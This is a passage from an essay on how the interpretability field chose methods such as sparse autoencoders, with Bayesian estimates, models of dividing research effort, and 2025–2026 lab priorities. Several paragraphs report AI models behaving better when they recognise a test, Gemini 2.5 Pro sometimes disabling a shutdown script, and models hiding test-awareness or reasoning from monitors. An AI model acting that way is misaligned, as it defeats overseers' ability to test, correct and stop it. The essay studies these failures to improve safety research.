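Scientists may also fail to imagine a rival that does exist. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that this happened repeatedly in the history of science, and his *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) argues that modern scientific institutions increasingly discourage unorthodox theories. If he is right, a failed search for rivals is weaker evidence than it appears, as Dellsén acknowledges.

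Interpretability had its own version of the no-alternatives argument. As Cammarata describes the reasoning behind SAEs, if a network really mixes unrelated concepts together, "there may be no alternative" to training a second model to separate them. But few groups were checking whether the network's own neurons could be used instead.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.) introduced another alternative in May 2026. It trains one language model to describe an activation vector in ordinary words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. On a benchmark that asks AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines. The training still rewards reconstruction, so some of the doubts about SAEs apply to this method too. But an outsider who took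 the lack of strong alternatives in 2024 as evidence for SAEs would have been relying on a search that had hardly begun.

The argument also applies less well to methods than to theories, because nothing guarantees that any interpretability method is good enough for safety work. If a theory is false, some other account of the world must be true, so researchers have something to find. If every alternative to SAEs fails, SAEs may be the best available method and still be useless.

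Choosing to work on an idea does not imply trusting it either. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) lists several good reasons to work on a theory that have nothing to do with whether it is right. A young physicist may choose the most popular theory to get a job, and a field may sensibly start with the approach that is easiest to develop. He adds that in fields with practical aims, such as the search for a cure, success ultimately depends on whether the product passes its tests. Safety work seems closer to medicine than to string theory in this respect.

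### Three claims about sparse autoencoders

The popularity of SAEs should have had very little effect on an outsider's confidence in their premise that neurons are not "a natural unit for human understanding" (Anthropic, 2023), because most papers assumed it. The 2026 work on neurons is more direct evidence and should lower confidence in the premise, though it is weaker evidence against superposition in the residual stream.

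A recent change at Anthropic is weak evidence on this point. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing focus on decomposing models completely into interpretable parts. The team now prioritises research likely to affect safety work within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and a concern that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Those would be good reasons to change priorities even if the premise behind SAEs were true.

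When a method is popular, many people can check an individual finding, such as the claim that a dictionary item represents Korean text, but their checks may share a flaw. An outsider should therefore judge each finding by the tests it has passed. A finding is more credible if changing the item alters the model's behaviour as predicted on inputs not used in the original discovery, and if the same procedure finds nothing similar in a randomised model.

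Adoption is some evidence that a method is useful, since people who use a tool every day may learn things about it that they never publish. In June 2026, participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic still described SAEs as a valuable tool and were extending them. But an outsider can also use the results of direct tests of usefulness and combine the two kinds of evidence in a rough calculation.

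### An illustrative estimate of usefulness

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that SAEs are useful, meaning they beat simpler methods at tasks such as detecting harmful requests. All the numbers here are illustrative. The starting odds are 3 to 7, or 0.43. The outsider then learns that much of the field has adopted SAEs and multiplies the odds by 4, the likelihood ratio for a unanimous cascade in the urn game. The odds become 1.71, or a 63 percent chance.

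Two independent tests then go badly. A useful method would fail each test 30 percent of the time and a useless one 70 percent of the time, so each failure multiplies the odds by 3/7:

$$\frac{3}{7} \times 4 \times \left(\frac{3}{7}\right)^2 \approx 0.31$$

This leaves the outsider 24 percent confident that the method works, less confident than before learning that anyone had adopted it. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

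| Change | Belief after adoption | Belief after both failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 24% |
| Starting belief of 10% | 31% | 8% |
| Starting belief of 50% | 80% | 42% |
| Adoption multiplies the odds by 1 | 30% | 7% |
| Adoption multiplies the odds by 10 | 81% | 44% |
| The tests share so much that they count as one | 63% | 42% |
| Weak tests (a useful method fails 45% of the time, a useless one 55%) | 63% | 53% |
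| Strong tests (a useful method fails 10% of the time, a useless one 90%) | 63% | 2% |

Within these ranges, the quality of the tests has the largest effect, moving the final belief between 2 and 53 percent, partly because it enters the calculation once for each test. An outsider can therefore improve the estimate more by finding out how often a useful method would fail tests like these than by counting the method's users.

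This conclusion depends on limiting the adoption ratio to 10. If ten researchers had each tested SAEs privately and independently, with evidence as good as a ball from the urns, the ratio would be 1,024 and the final belief would be 99 percent despite both failures. So treating researchers who followed others as independent sources of evidence is the worst mistake an outsider could make.

For SAEs, a ratio of 4 is probably too high, and 2 seems more reasonable, because most of the rush came before the large comparisons with baselines. The two main tests, by DeepMind's team and by Kantamneni and colleagues, also shared some researchers and SAEs, so they might count as one and a half independent tests. With both corrections, the final belief is 19 percent. This is close to the original 24 percent because the lower ratio reduces the belief and counting fewer independent tests raises it.

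The estimate covers tasks in which researchers name the concept in advance. The same two tests are weaker evidence about whether SAEs help people discover concepts they hadn't thought of. An outsider who starts with a 30 percent belief that SAEs are useful for discovery, and uses an adoption ratio of 2, should end up between 19 percent, if the tests count in full, and 46 percent, if they don't count at all.

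## How widely AI safety research should spread its effort

An outsider who gives sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only a 20 percent chance of being useful may still want some researchers to work on them. How likely a method is to work is a separate question from how many people should work on it. An extra researcher usually adds less to a crowded method than to a neglected one, so researchers need not all work on the method most likely to succeed.

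### Dividing people between two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can build toy models and guess. Everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays, and they have not yet found the structure.

The story comes with a model. Suppose at most one of two methods can solve a problem. The first is the right one with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, which leaves a 10 percent chance that neither is. If $n$ people work on the right method, they solve the problem with probability $1-e^{-0.03n}$. Ten people would have a 26 percent chance and fifty a 78 percent chance, so the first recruits matter most. When $n$ of $N$ people work on the first method, the chance that somebody solves the problem is

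$$0.6\,(1-e^{-0.03n}) + 0.3\,(1-e^{-0.03(N-n)})$$

Kitcher shows that the best number for the first method is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities and $k$ is how quickly a method responds to extra people, here 0.03. For 100 people this gives $(3+0.69)/0.06$, or about 62.

| People on the first method | People on the second method | Chance of solving the problem |
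|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 57% |
| 90 | 10 | 64% |
| 80 | 20 | 68% |
| 62 | 38 | 71% |
| 50 | 50 | 70% |
| 0 | 100 | 29% |

If each person works on the method they think is likelier to succeed, all 100 choose the first, which is the top row. Everyone's beliefs are the same in every row, so the chance of success changes only because people do different work. Moving ten people off the first method achieves almost half of the possible gain. The results barely change between 62 and 50 people on the first method, so a planner doesn't need to know the probabilities precisely.

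Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. Someone who wants only to hold true beliefs has little reason to pursue a theory they think is inferior, except as a member of a community that wants to find the truth. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, physical arguments seemed to show that continents could not move, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable.

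According to the formula, spreading out becomes more worthwhile as a field grows. If $kN$ is smaller than $\ln p_1 - \ln p_2$, everyone should work on the likelier method. With the numbers above, that applies to any field of 23 people or fewer. A field of 50, roughly the number of full-time positions Anthropic counted in mechanistic interpretability in April 2024, should split 37 to 13, and a field of 1,000 should split almost evenly.

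These results assume that the first few people on a method achieve the most. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Suppose each method reaches its full potential only with 120 people. If all 100 researchers work on the method more likely to succeed, they have a 56 percent chance of success. Splitting them 62 to 38 lowers it to 39 percent. Genome-wide studies also needed a critical mass, since no single laboratory could recruit enough participants to detect anything.

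### Credit for being first

Nobody assigns scientists to methods, so a good division of effort has to come from their own choices or from institutions. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that science's custom of rewarding only the first discoverer helps allocate effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society.

In the example with 100 people, suppose all the credit goes to one person chosen at random from those working on the successful method. If everyone works on the first method, each has a 0.57 percent chance of getting the credit. A person who switches to the second method has a 0.89 percent chance, because no one else is working on it. People gain by switching until about 80 work on the first method and 20 on the second. That split gives the field a 68 percent chance of success, so people who care only about credit achieve about four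 fifths of the possible gain.

Baccara and colleagues found that large citation rewards need not draw anyone to a neglected field, which seems to conflict with this. But in their model the reward goes to the first people who join a field and doesn't shrink when they share it, whereas here each newcomer reduces everyone else's chance.

The argument works only if researchers know roughly what everyone else is working on and agree about each method's prospects. Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models changes their behaviour qualitatively. Nobody has a good count of who uses which interpretability method, so a newcomer could easily misjudge how crowded one is. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) also disputes the favourable view of the priority rule. It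 argues that the rule looks quite different once we consider how news of discoveries spreads through a community, and that the rule can disadvantage some researchers.

The rule probably gives researchers little reason to do the work that would have helped most with SAEs, which was testing them against simpler methods. A researcher who finds a new kind of feature can claim a discovery, but one who shows that a popular method performs worse than a linear probe may get less credit and annoy more colleagues. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) argues that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand of this kind.

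### Followers and mavericks

In Kitcher's model, scientists choose between known methods. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) instead simulates scientists searching for good approaches they haven't yet seen. The model represents a topic as a landscape in which each point is an approach, meaning a combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory. A point's height is how significant the results of that approach would be. Scientists start in the flat areas and learn a point's height only when they or someone else tries that approach.

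Some of the simulated scientists ignored one another. They took a step, kept going if the new point was higher, and turned in a random direction if it was lower. Others were "followers", who favoured approaches that colleagues had already taken, or "mavericks", who avoided them. A community of followers did worse than one whose members ignored one another, and a community of mavericks did far better than both. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive, so Weisberg and Muldoon think a mixture is ideal in many fields.

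Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson replied in 2015 that deliberately looking for new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that the apparent case for dividing labour came from errors in the original work. The 2009 simulation also used a simple landscape, and its scientists all agreed about which results were significant. Later landscape models by Johanna Thoma and Samuli Pöyhönen still suggest that variety helps people explore more of the possibilities, but we can infer little about real fields from the size of the mavericks' advantage in the 2009 simulation.

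### When to concentrate and when to spread

AI safety researchers have good reasons to concentrate on one method. They can share software, trained dictionaries and expertise, and some experiments are too large for a small team. They may also have little time before developers build much more powerful systems. If the 100 people in Kitcher's example had a third of the time, and progress were proportional to time, $k$ would fall to 0.01. The best split would then put 85 people on the likelier method and 15 on the other, but the chance of success would be less than one percentage point higher than with all 100 on the likelier method. With a fifth of the time, all 100 should work on the likelier method.

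But the case for concentrating assumes that the field has judged the methods correctly. If it has the two probabilities the wrong way round, then with the original amount of time, a field that split its researchers 62 to 38 would still succeed 66 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a field that put everyone on its favourite method. Interpretability researchers have had to revise their views of SAEs and neurons within about two years, so a mistake of this size is quite possible.

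Spreading research across several methods protects a field against the failure of any one method only if the methods can fail independently. Three variants of the sparse autoencoder that share a premise give little protection, however many teams work on each, because all three could fail if that premise is wrong.

Safety work also needs several methods at once, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 20 percent of dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent of dangerous actions get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 11 percent get past both, and if the monitors fail on exactly the same cases, the second adds nothing. A method that is slightly worse than the favourite can still be worth developing if it makes different mistakes.

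Researchers can get some of the benefits of concentration without all using the same method. In the ImageNet contest, teams with rival systems worked with the same photographs and scoring. Interpretability researchers could share models, test prompts and computing resources while disagreeing about what to look for inside the models.

### Which ways of keeping variety are practical

In 2023, the philosophers Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor assessed ways that real communities might keep several options open long enough to test them, which is known in Zollman's models as transient diversity. They wanted communities to explore enough to find the best option without wasting years on poor ones. The table summarises their judgements.

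| How a community could keep several options open | Wu and O'Connor's view |
|---|---|
| Funders reserve some money for less promising methods | Promising, and easiest where a few funders dominate |
| Funders use lotteries to choose among acceptable proposals | Useful when experts disagree about what is promising and accuracy matters more than speed |
| Fields recruit people from more varied backgrounds and promote work that colleagues have overlooked | Worth doing, at low cost and risk |
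| Governments require companies to share their research | Worth doing, perhaps after a delay so that companies still have a reason to pay for it |
| Scientists communicate less | Usually too wasteful |
| Scientists stay stubborn or favour evidence for their own views | Too risky to encourage, and hard to change anyway |

Temporary isolation can be a useful exception to communication between research teams. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced an image of a black hole, each worked separately with its own method before comparing results. This stopped one team's mistake from spreading to the others. Teams auditing an AI model could do the same.

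Wu and O'Connor also describe why funding is hard to use well. Experts often disagree about which methods are promising, so a funder may not know which ones need protection. A laboratory with expensive equipment can't change topics quickly. Researchers who take on unlikely projects run a greater risk of finding nothing, so it may be fair to compensate them. More diversity isn't always better. It can lead to permanent disagreement, and tobacco companies exploited it by funding research on asbestos to create doubt about the main cause of lung disease.

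Unlike laboratory scientists, interpretability researchers can move from SAEs to neurons without replacing any equipment, so a modest grant could redirect their work quickly, but a change in fashion could do so just as easily. Many of these researchers also work for companies, so a rule about sharing results might matter more than public grants, though companies would object that some results reveal how to build more capable systems or evade their monitors.

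### DeepMind's advice and its critics

DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It advised researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety, then a downstream "proxy task" to stand in for that goal if nobody can test it yet. It also advised them to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, linear probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only if these fail. For exploratory work, the team recommended setting a time limit in advance. It aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is promising.

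One of its main examples, which Nanda also used in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The team used simple steering, and SAEs did not improve on it.

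Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. DeepMind researchers read the model's reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to study its internals.

The advice should make a field less likely to concentrate on a method that performs worse than a baseline, but it could also lead researchers to concentrate on problems that produce quick results. A neural network researcher in the 1990s who relied on a two-week check would have given up. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the online discussion that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. He later clarified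 that his complaint applied more to other parts of AI safety than to DeepMind's work. Others replied that most progress is incremental, and that AI researchers' curiosity had helped create the dangers of AI.

Proxy tasks may also steer research away from understanding, because a method can score well on them without explaining anything. DeepMind's team replied that a task can itself test understanding, as the exercise on uncovering a model's hidden goal did. A falsifiable prediction can also test it. This answers the general objection to proxy tasks, but researchers still have to choose tasks of this kind over easier ones. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review posted on LessWrong, points out that the team told researchers to keep checking that a task still tracks its goal, but did not explain when or how they should check, or who should do it.

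The team agreed that some of the field should pursue basic science, but its members disagreed about how much. They argued that too many researchers were already doing so, and that the next person should probably choose something more practical. This is the right kind of argument, since in Kitcher's model the best choice for one more person depends on where everyone else is working. But the team also admitted that it struggled to tell whether reverse-engineering was overcrowded. And if everyone follows advice meant for the next person, too many researchers will move to practical work.

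Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was harsher. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety, so his criticism wasn't just hindsight. He now wrote that the approach had dominated for years, that the disappointing outcome was "entirely foreseeable", and that the community should examine its deference to a few admired researchers. But his scepticism covered mechanistic interpretability as a whole, and the work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that rejecting all of it would have been a mistake too.

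*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a broader agenda than DeepMind's. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who come from more than ten companies, universities and non-profit groups, cover improvements to the methods, ways to apply them and the social problems the field faces. Newcomers can use a long list of problems like this to find alternatives to the most popular method. However, funders can't use it to work out how many people each problem deserves, and no one would be directed to problems that all the experts who contributed to it had overlooked.

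Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction to DeepMind's. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that the team would focus on monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't mention in their written reasoning and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so simply reading what the model wrote, which worked on Gemini, may become less reliable.

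The two announcements aren't fully independent, because DeepMind's team used Lindsey's work as an example and Lindsey commented on its draft. But the teams' working methods differ. By DeepMind's account, Lindsey's team explores freely and uses objective tasks mostly to check its findings at the end. If the two teams keep choosing their methods separately, a shared focus on near-term safety is less risky than a shared method would be, though that focus leaves out research that might take five or ten years to become useful.

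### The mix of methods and money in 2026

Interpretability researchers now use more methods than they did when enthusiasm for SAEs peaked, though nobody has measured how much of the work uses each one. They still use SAEs, and in June 2026 Anthropic presented a variant that works with averages over a whole turn of a conversation. Groups at Goodfire, Transluce and Anthropic study individual neurons. Researchers also use natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in ordinary words. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these to find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They confirmed the findings with other methods, and released the training code and trained versions for popular open models.

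That release could help other groups test the method and could also start another rush. Freely available SAEs had both effects. Natural language autoencoders and SAEs both learn by reconstructing activations, so they may miss some of the same things. Counting them as two entirely separate methods would exaggerate the field's variety.

AI companies, investors, governments and philanthropists fund AI safety research. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million. A call like this can protect neglected methods, as Wu and O'Connor recommend. But one funder's judgement then affects all 21 areas, so several funders with different views would be safer.

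Independent groups may also become less independent. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A deal could give research on neurons far more computing power, but it could also leave one fewer group free to publish evidence against a large company's preferred method.

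### Whether AI research agents widen the search

AI agents now do some of this research, which could make it much cheaper to test neglected methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and trained a model for about 30 minutes to try to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks.

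The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not used. The researchers had at most eight hours each, so the result doesn't show what the researchers could have done with months. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve their performance, which suggests they don't need that guidance but doesn't show how varied their own ideas were.

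AI agents could narrow the range of research if people let them choose what to work on. They may reuse existing ideas or settle for their first attempt, and an agent that starts from the literature will find the most papers about the most popular method. Many copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), a thousand copies provide about as much information as two independent opinions.

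A laboratory can assign AI agents to methods in a way it can't assign scientists. Wu and O'Connor saw scientists' freedom to choose their own topics as the main obstacle to an ideal division of labour. Agents don't need to publish in a fashionable area to get a job, so a laboratory could direct half of them to a method it considers unlikely to work. In Kitcher's example, a workforce of 1,000 should split almost evenly, 512 to 488, so adding agents strengthens the case for spreading effort. Using agents built on models from several developers would make the agents' mistakes less similar.

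AI agents may also draw effort towards problems that are easy to score. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly because an agent's mistakes are harder to catch where success depends on human judgement, as it does in much of interpretability. If agents make rapid progress on measurable failures, people may need to spend more time on those that are harder to measure.

### Measures and what they would cost

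A funder could reserve a share of its money for rivals to the leading method that rest on different premises. In Kitcher's example, moving ten of 100 people from the leading method to a neglected one lowers the leading method's chance of success by one percentage point, while the neglected method adds almost eight points. But such projects usually fail. The ten people in the example have a 92 percent chance of producing no solution, so the funder has to accept a poor record and offer them contracts that don't depend on success.

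Funders and journals could also ask for a comparison with a well-tuned simple method and a null test, such as running the same procedure on a randomised model. Good comparisons take work. For its experiment on harmful requests, DeepMind used almost 9,000 prompts and had to remove quirks that made the task too easy. A null test that trained a full set of SAEs on each of 20 randomised models would cost between $4.2 million and $7 million in computing, based on Potts's estimate for Gemma Scope, though a test on one layer would cost far less. Requiring these tests too early could lead researchers to abandon a method that needs development, so it makes sense to require them when someone claims that a method is useful or has revealed what a model learned, and not for every exploratory paper.

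Researchers who drop a method could publish a short note on what they tried and how large a benefit would have to be for their test to detect it. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for explaining DeepMind's change of course because "most people pivot quietly". Writing a note might take a few days and earn little credit, and companies may not want competitors to read it. A bad negative result could also discourage good work, as Palmer's may have done with ulcers. The details of the test are therefore as important as the result, because they let readers notice errors like Palmer's use of the wrong stain.

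Finally, a funder could set a date for reviewing each large investment and state in advance which results would lead it to spend more or less. Anthropic's and DeepMind's teams could do this for their own programmes. A review of SAEs six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* might have prompted comparisons with probes a year before they happened. But reviews take researchers' time and encourage them to choose projects that will look good by the deadline. They also especially disadvantage methods that need something nobody has yet, as deep networks needed data and faster computers. Supporters of such a method could name what is missing and agree to a review when it becomes available, but if it never does, the funder may keep paying for a method that doesn't work.
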